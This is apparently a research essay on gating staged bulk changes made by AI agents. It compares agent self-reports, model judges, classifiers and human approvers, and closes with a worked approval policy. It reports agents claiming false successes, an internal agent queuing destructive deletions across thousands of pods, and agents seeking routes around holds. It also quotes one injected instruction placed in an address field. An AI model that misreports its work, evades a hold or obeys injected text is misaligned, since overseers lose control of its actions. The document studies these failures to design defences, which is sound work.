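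Simple word-count classifiers, trained on labeled examples, reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of conversations, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. That comparison seems unfair because the two figures imply different test sets. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, which implies that about 7% of its conversations were false successes. The judge's flags were 58% correct, which implies about 45%. In a set with that many false successes, flagging 10% of conversations could find at most 22% of them, even if every flag were correct. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the better comparison is 0.83 against the best judge's 0.64, which still clearly favors the classifier.

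Hiding the agent's words from the judge seems to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of Advani's judges, improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when he removed the agent's closing message. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites a study of code review in which removing misleading descriptions restored a model's ability to find faults, while warning the model about the descriptions did not. The judge of the retailer's canary should therefore see the old addresses, the new addresses and the label rejections, but not the agent's summary.

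None of these experiments asked a model to compare a canary's metrics with a control's. The closest test is the second half of Advani's study, which used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. The judges saw a log of the agent's calls to the apps, with no prose. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing, even though it had received a hint that an agent can't complete a task requiring a change if it only makes calls that read data.

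A short program could apply that hint without error by searching the log for a call that changes something. The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and newer ones may read logs better. Even so, it makes little sense to ask a model for a comparison that a program can calculate.

### Judges that compute a fixed check

Most of these studies measured models against a fixed check. A program ran the tests on GPT-5's patches, looked for the refund in the database or counted the files an agent had opened. Without these checks, the researchers wouldn't have known when a judge was wrong.

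A list of phrases can beat a model on a narrow question. To sort failed customer-service conversations, Advani wrote patterns that look for wording such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". People who read 200 of the sorted conversations agreed with the patterns on 91.5% and with GPT-5 on 83.5%. The patterns cost almost nothing to run, but the comparison favored them because the sample left out messages they had marked as ambiguous.

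A fixed check has the advantage that the retailer can work out its errors in advance. The apartment-number check gives the same result whatever the agent writes in its report. Its known errors are missing lost letters, such as the "B" in "Flat B", and flagging duplicates that were correctly removed. A person can add a rule for each.

Trained classifiers are less useful for a one-off job. Advani's score fell to about 0.69 when a classifier trained on airline conversations judged retail ones, or the reverse. It recovered to about 0.8 with 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class from the new setting. The retailer doesn't have 50 known bad conversions of its own addresses to train a classifier on.

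A second model could still reasonably be used to look for faults that nobody wrote a check for. It could read 40 pairs of old and new addresses in a fresh session and list anything that seems lost. Each suspicion could become a fixed check that runs on all 400. Someone would spend a few minutes on each false suspicion, but the retailer would be no worse off than before if the model misses a fault.

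### A second model that approves each command

The best data on both types of error come from a product already in use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that checks each risky command before the agent runs it, and blocks the command if it looks dangerous and the user hasn't authorized it. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the second model to allow a bad command, and in tests the second model did worse when they were included.

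The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews whatever the filter flags:

| | Safe commands blocked (10,000 from staff use) | Dangerous commands allowed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step removed nearly all the false alarms but let through more than twice as many dangerous commands. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the system shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

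In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes it relied on an earlier approval of a similar action. In a staged bulk action, where the user approves 400 changes and the next request is for 4,000 of the same kind, a model like this could easily take the first approval as covering the second. A gate should therefore require a new approval for each stage and state the number of records.

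A low false-alarm rate can also add up when an agent makes many calls. If the retailer's agent used a separate command for each of the 400 addresses, and the blocks were independent, the chance of at least one false block would be:

1 − 0.996⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

Another reason to have the agent write one conversion program instead of editing each record is that there would be only a few commands to judge.

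Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by telling the agent why the classifier blocked a command and letting it look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. That works for a coding task that can be done in many ways. A promotion gate should be stricter, because an agent that looks for a way around a hold could find one that the gate doesn't cover.

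The classifier has stopped at least one large bulk action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The danger was visible in those commands, but a command to run a conversion program on 400 rows would look routine unless the classifier worked out from the code what happens to a second address line.

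### People who approve requests

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

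Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue is the likely explanation, though part of the drop could arise because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

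People may not always be this bad. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. It doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100% on the only measure it published.

But ordinary users don't seem much more careful. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% in its earlier post. The high rate is partly justified because most requests are harmless, but people also learn to expect to say yes. Each request to approve a safe command acts like a false alarm, and Meta's engineers similarly stopped investigating checks that failed too often.

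Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are probably about preference, such as wanting a different design, so they don't prove that people spot dangers. They do suggest that people read the plans. Promoting a stage is more like approving a plan, and the retailer's three stages need only two promotions. If the agent asked for approval every 400 records instead, someone would have to answer about a hundred requests.

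### What reviewers do when they trust the work

Reviewers also check less when they are told the work is reliable. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers checked briefs that might contain a wrong figure. The drafter's true error rate was 30%. Reviewers who were told this rate looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3% looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure.

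The reviewers' skill didn't change. They corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 wrong figures that got through, across the three groups, came from reviews where nobody had looked up such a line. The instructions gave reviewers the costs of checking and of errors, so the experiment shows how effort changes with a stated error rate. It is weaker evidence of how an employee with a deadline would behave.

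The false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes of work, at the stated 600 minutes for each error that got through. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if an error took less than about 95 minutes to fix.

The retailer's gate could cause the same problem by putting "400 of 400 updates succeeded" at the top of the approval screen. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that a team can stop reviewing a kind of task after about 3/q checks without an error, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. The retailer's margin for the third stage was 0.28%, so it would need a little over 1,000 clean checks, whereas Atlassian went ahead after 30.

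### When there are more changes than reviewers can read

Each extra change leaves less attention for the others. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that aimed to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. Near the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

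The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without a comment. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

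Applied to 100 changes at the start, these figures give roughly the following:

| | Early level | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People did more careful reviewing in total, but the number of changes no person looked at grew about ninefold. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. That could mean the old reviews caught little, the automated reviewers did well, or reversals are a poor measure of harm. He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses defects and incidents that don't lead to a reversal, and that they studied only one company, which had unlimited spending on AI tools.

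A company with a hundred agents making bulk changes might run out of reviewers, unlike a retailer with one address job. Requiring a person to approve every promotion would then lead to more approvals without comment. Written rules should set which promotions need a person's approval.

### The two errors compared

Suppose 5% of the stages that come up for promotion are harmful. If a judge approves a share a of harmful stages and blocks a share b of sound ones, then:

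harmful share of approved stages = 0.05 × a / (0.05 × a + 0.95 × (1 − b))

The table below borrows a and b from the nearest experiments, and assumes b is zero where nobody measured it.

| Judge | Nearest test | Harmful cases approved | Sound cases blocked | Harmful share of approved stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Its own report on failed tasks (Advani) | 45% | Not measured | 2.3% |
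| Second model | Real commands in Claude Code (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Person | Planted commands in Claude Code (Anthropic) | 86% | Not measured | 4.3% |

Approval by a person who clicks through requests lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.3%, so it provides almost no information. The second model's approval lowers the risk to below 1%.

Whether that is low enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a hold costs the retailer $200 in staff time and finds any fault, and each damaged address costs $10 to fix. If the action is faulty, the third stage would damage 1,056 addresses, which would cost $10,560 to fix. A hold is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 200 / 10,560, or about 1.9%. With these figures, only the second model's approval would justify promotion.

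The three tests used different tasks, so their figures shouldn't decide a real case. Only the people and the classifier judged the same items, which were commands whose danger was plain from the text. The retailer's fault is harder to see, so all three judges would probably approve harmful actions more often there than they did in the tests. *Counting the Bandages* similarly notes that experiments with planted defects can overstate how well reviewers find natural ones.

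People may also do better than the testers when they decide twice instead of 50 times, though fewer decisions don't guarantee careful attention. The Azure release manager bypassed a correct stop, but had a reason and argued for it instead of clicking through without thinking.

Having a distracted person review the commands the classifier allows adds little. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors were independent of the classifier's, so people and models apparently miss some of the same dangerous commands.

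A person adds much more by looking at evidence that the other judges haven't weighed. In the retailer's canary, the label lookup rejects 20 addresses, and the agent damaged 12 of them. As calculated earlier, someone who reads 20 random records has about an even chance of seeing any damage. If they instead read any ten of the rejected addresses, with the old address beside the new one, they will see at least two missing apartment numbers.

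## What written rules say about who may promote, with a worked policy

A person who reads ten rejected addresses next to their old versions will probably find the retailer's fault, but that reading has to be part of someone's job, and a written rule can require it. Published rules mostly cover releasing a new version of an agent or approving a single action, and promoting a bulk action is neither.

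### Rules for new versions of an agent

AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* (an SME is a subject-matter expert) sorts changes to an agent into three tiers. A small rewording of the prompt needs only automated checks. A new tool or a restructured prompt also needs a colleague's review. A different model or more autonomy needs approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner. The automated checks always run first, so nobody spends time reviewing a version that fails them. AWS also wants the pass criteria in writing, because approvers without objective standards make inconsistent decisions.

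AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, a guide to automated release pipelines, adds that measures such as task accuracy need explicit thresholds that block promotion. Thresholds that are too loose let bad versions through, and ones that are too tight block legitimate work, so AWS suggests starting from the agent's current performance and tightening the thresholds as its record grows. The retailer will run its job once and has no record to start from, so it has to base its thresholds on the number of mistakes it can fix.

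AWS also defines the rollback target as a version the team has explicitly marked as known-good, because the previous version may be an hour old and unproven. For the retailer, this means checking the saved copy of the addresses before the run starts. If last month's import already damaged some of them, restoring the copy will bring the damage back.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, uses "promotion gate" to mean a check that an agent must pass before it gets more authority, for example to issue refunds instead of only drafting them. These gates don't cover the step from 400 records to 4,000. But the Forum treats any expansion of scope as a controlled change that needs new evidence and a new signature, and a stage ten times larger should be treated the same way. The Forum also calls for two named people for each deployment: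 an operations owner, who watches the live agent and intervenes, and a risk owner, who approves any expansion.

### Rules for single actions

AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent may take alone, those it may take while notifying an operator, and those it must ask about first. The baseline in AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is no approval for reading data, one reviewer for a low-risk write, and stricter approval for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. The address change therefore needs at least one reviewer.

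AWS wants the final risk rating of a request to come from fixed rules, not a language model. A model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be misled by it, for example if somebody has typed "routine test, no review needed" into an address field.

AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if they cover a specific command or resource and someone can revoke them. The retailer's approval should specify the exact program file and the list of records, because "run the conversion program on the customer table" would cover all three stages.

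Release tools can enforce such a pause. In AWS Step Functions, a workflow issues a token and stops until an approval application returns it with a yes or no. The reviewer never handles the credentials. If nobody answers in time, the workflow can escalate to someone else or apply a safe default, typically blocking the operation. Argo Rollouts and Flagger have similar pauses.

AWS's advice on new versions differs here by allowing automatic approval of a low-risk change when the approver doesn't respond. The retailer's gate should hold instead, because reformatting addresses looks low-risk, and automatic approval could promote the fault to the whole table while the approver is on holiday.

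Governments have published stricter advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A table of home addresses arguably fails that test. For organizations that go ahead, the agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when a person has to approve an action. They want several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, and several agents plus a person to approve high-stakes ones. Relying on several agents alone looks weak, given how often models make the same mistakes.

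Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks for human approval at high-stakes or irreversible steps. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends enforcing approval through system controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox apparently "forgot" its instruction.

IMDA also describes how Dayos, an automation company, divides work between an agent and its engineers. Dayos scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it:

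| Share of requests | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | The agent proposes, the person who asked confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to data mappings | The agent diagnoses, and an engineer approves the fix |
| 10% | Security changes | People only |

A customer's request to correct her own address resembles the first group, because she can check the result. The retailer's 39,600 customers did not request changes, so nobody is waiting to confirm each one, and the same edit belongs in a stricter group when an agent makes it in bulk. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in license costs, but the case study gives no error rates. Like the other rules here, Dayos's rests on judgment and experience rather than a trial.

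### The best case for each decider

An agent that has just processed all 400 addresses can decide at 2 a.m. whether to promote. It may also know that an odd result is correct, such as an address from which it removed a duplicate apartment number. But it is judging its own work, and even in a fresh session it may repeat its misunderstanding of second address lines. It is reasonable to let the agent promote only when a fixed check passes, but then the result of the check determines whether to promote, and the agent only carries it out.

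A separate gate applies the same limits at every stage, and people choose those limits before they see any results. The World Economic Forum accepts such coded checks in place of a person when there are too many actions to review, and says no critical boundary should depend on AI oversight alone. But a gate can use only the metrics people give it. One that counted only failed writes would have promoted the retailer's first stage.

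Adding metrics helps only with faults that somebody has imagined, so it is better to write checks that don't depend on predicting each fault. The retailer's gate could list every word and number that disappeared from an address, and hold the promotion if the list contains anything beyond agreed changes such as "Street" becoming "St". This would catch a lost "Flat B" as well as a lost "Flat 12", even if nobody had thought about apartments.

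A person can notice problems that no check covers, such as a tower block whose residents now all share one address, and can ask whether the reformatting is worth doing at all. The objection to relying on human approval is that people tend to approve almost everything. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security expects reviewers to start well, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them with nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

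Brandwine prefers accountability. Amazon's logs record which agent acted on whose behalf, and the employee who deployed the agent answers for any outage it causes. That gives employees a reason to set limits carefully, but it can't restore a lost apartment number. Amazon doesn't seem to rely on accountability alone. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes after it lost orders in an incident where an agent had drawn advice from an outdated internal wiki.

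Brandwine's evidence counts against asking a person to approve every step, but much less against asking for two decisions a week. The World Economic Forum suggests rotating approvers and testing them on cases with known answers, which the retailer can do easily. It can add one pair with a deliberate error to the 20 pairs of old and new addresses it shows the approver. An approver who doesn't report the error hasn't read the pairs, and the approval shouldn't count.

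AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning. This calls for caution, because in the experiments with models as judges, some judged better without the agent's explanations. Nobody seems to have tested this on people approving a bulk action, but showing the address pairs first and the reasoning afterward takes no extra work.

### Should anyone be able to stop, and only a few to widen?

The right to promote should be narrower than the right to hold, because a mistaken promotion does more harm. At the retailer, a mistaken hold delays the work by about a day, while a mistaken promotion damages about 120 addresses at the second stage and over a thousand at the third. AWS's rules already make it easier to roll back than to promote, since either a person or an alarm can start a rollback but promotion needs a clean signal.

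The obvious drawback is that false stops add up. Suppose five parties may stop the run: the agent, the gate, the table's owner, the engineer responsible for the label job, and the support team. If each wrongly stops 2% of sound stages, and they do so independently:

chance of a false stop = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

In exchange, the five would rarely all miss a real fault. If each independently missed half of the harmful stages, about 3% would get past all five. In practice their mistakes will overlap, so the true figure would be higher.

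Ten percent is tolerable when a false stop delays the work by a day, but the proposal needs three amendments. Some changes do harm if they stop halfway. For example, a shop that pauses a price rise partway charges different prices for similar goods, so its owner should mark safe stopping points in advance.

Anyone may hold the rollout, but rolling back also has to be a separate right, because a rollback is itself a bulk write and can overwrite a customer's own correction. The retailer should roll back only with one tested restore script that skips any address edited since the agent wrote it.

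Lifting a hold has the same effect as widening, so only people who may promote should be able to lift one. Otherwise the right to stop an action means little, as when Azure's release manager bypassed Gandalf's first correct verdict. Whoever lifts a hold should record the reason.

### A policy for the 40,000 addresses

The policy below assumes that the label job starts at midnight and that in each stage staff can correct 100 extra rejected labels by hand. A *new rejection* is an address that the delivery-point lookup accepts in the saved copy but rejects in the agent's version. All counts after the second stage are cumulative.

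| | After stage 1 (400 changed) | After stage 2 (4,400 changed) | After stage 3 (39,600 changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals and limits | No number lost; at most 4 new rejections; label job done by 6 a.m. | No number lost; at most 6 new rejections; label job done by 6 a.m.; at most 3 delivery complaints in a week | No number lost; at most 100 new rejections; label job done by 6 a.m. |
| Required data | Old and new versions of all 400; one label run that began after the last write | The same for all 4,400; seven label runs; a week of complaints from the original inbox | The same for all 39,600; seven label runs |
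| Decider | Gate, then the table's owner | Gate, then the table's owner and the label engineer | Gate, then the table's owner |
| Pass | Start stage 2 | Start stage 3 | Close the job; delete the saved copy after 30 days |
| Fail | Hold; restore the stage at 8 p.m. unless the owner cancels | The same, except that complaints lead to a hold while both people decide | Keep the copy; the owner chooses between restoring and correcting by hand |
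| Missing data | Hold and alert the owner | Hold and alert both people | Keep the copy and alert the owner |

The limits on new rejections follow from the earlier margins of 2.5% for the second stage and 0.28% for the third. In the second stage, with 4 new rejections among 400 addresses, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, which is within the margin. A fifth rejection would raise that upper bound to 2.6%, which exceeds it. In the third stage, the upper bound is 0.27% with 6 new rejections among 4,400 addresses, which is within the margin, and 0.30% with 7, which exceeds it.

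The policy sets the complaint limit at 3 in a week because, with 4,400 changed customers, that limit would stop a harmless change only about 1% of the time and miss a tenfold rise in complaints about 2% of the time. It sets no complaint limit for the first stage because 400 customers are too few for a count to be informative, but the owner should read any complaints that arrive.

The table's owner and the label engineer set the limits before the first write and store them in a file that the agent can read but not edit. The agent may suggest checks. Nobody may raise a limit during the run. The owner may accept a particular flagged address if they give a written reason.

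The database writes its own log to an account that the label engineer controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete a log. They also recommend issuing credentials only when an agent needs them for a high-impact action. The gate can therefore give the agent a temporary password that covers only the records in the current stage and expires when the stage ends. The agent can't start the next stage without a new password, whatever it concludes about the last one.

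A program that fails may not run again unchanged, unless the owner has recorded why the failure was a false alarm. A corrected program gets one retry, on 400 addresses that the agent hasn't touched, and a second failure ends the job until both people have reviewed it. If a faulty program causes new rejections in 2.5% of addresses, a sample of 400 will contain 10 rejections on average, but about 3% of samples will contain 4 or fewer and pass. Five attempts would raise the chance of passing at least once to about 14%.

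The agent may, on its own, propose a promotion, hold the run at any time, and call the restore script for the current stage. It may not lift a hold or write its own undo. When the gate holds, it should also give the agent the reason. Brandwine says that an agent without permission for one route looks for another, and that explaining the hold has worked much better. The explanation supplements the expired password.

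### Running the policy

Suppose the first stage runs on a Monday at 2 p.m. If everything passes, the owner spends 15 minutes reviewing the evidence at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and approves the second stage. A week later, the owner and the label engineer spend 20 minutes each, and the third stage starts. By then, almost eight days have passed and the two of them have spent 55 minutes in total, not counting the time taken to write the checks.

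The check for lost numbers would immediately stop the agent that drops apartment numbers, but in this case we assume nobody wrote that check. At 2:15 p.m. the lookup finds the example's 12 new rejections, against a limit of 4, so the gate holds and cancels the agent's password. The owner reads the 12 pairs in 15 minutes and sees what is missing. The script restores the old addresses at 8 p.m., before the label job runs, so no parcel leaves with a damaged address. On Tuesday someone spends 30 minutes reviewing the corrected program, and the owner spends 15 minutes approving the retry, which starts at 2 p.m. The fault delays the work by a day and takes an hour of people's time. If the agent had finished, it would have damaged about 1,188 addresses, which would cost $11,880 to fix at the $10 each assumed earlier.

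Suppose the agent correctly removes the duplicate from three addresses like "Flat 12, Flat 12". The check counts each number's occurrences, so it falsely reports three losses and the gate holds. If the owner is at work, they can read and accept the three changes in ten minutes. This delays nothing, because the gate is waiting for the overnight label run anyway. If nobody answers by 8 p.m., the script restores the 400 good addresses, and the next day the owner spends 25 minutes recording the false alarm and approving a repeat.

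| Event | Extra delay | Extra human time |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault in stage 1 | 1 day | 60 minutes |
| False alarm, owner answers | None | 10 minutes |
| False alarm, nobody answers | 1 day | 25 minutes |
| Four unrelated complaints after stage 2 | A few hours | 20 minutes |

The last row assumes five minutes to read each complaint. In a clean run, most of the delay is the week of waiting for complaints, not the approvals. A retailer could skip that week and finish in about two days, but it would lose its best chance of learning about a fault that no check covers. The addresses have been untidy for years, so another week hardly matters.

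### When the agent may promote its own work

Human time matters more when there are many jobs. A hundred clean runs a week would take about 92 hours of approvals, more than two full-time jobs, and a company in that position will want to leave some promotions to agents. It is cheaper to let the agent decide when the expected damage is less than the cost of asking a person:

records in the next stage < c / (p × f × d)

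Here c is the cost of a person's review, p is the chance that a stage the agent approves is harmful, f is the share of records that a harmful stage damages, and d is the cost of repairing one record. If a review takes 15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, c is $10. With p at the 2.3% worked out earlier and d at $10, the agent could promote itself to a stage of up to about 1,450 addresses if a fault damages 3% of records, as in the retailer's case. If a fault could damage every record, as Atlassian's did, the limit is 43. Both limits are below the 4,000 addresses in the retailer's second stage, so the agent could not start that stage alone.

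The formula assumes that the person always finds the fault, which biases it toward asking. The 2.3% is also a rough number. A company should replace it with a figure from its own past jobs of the same kind, much as Meta's RADAR evaluates a runbook by its past results.

The cost of repair has the largest effect on how many records the agent may change without approval. If the agent writes to a spare column that no other program reads, discarding a bad address costs perhaps a cent. The limit then rises to about 43,000 records even if every one is wrong, so the agent could reasonably process all 39,600 without asking anyone. Copying that column into the live table would still go through the three stages and need the two approvals.
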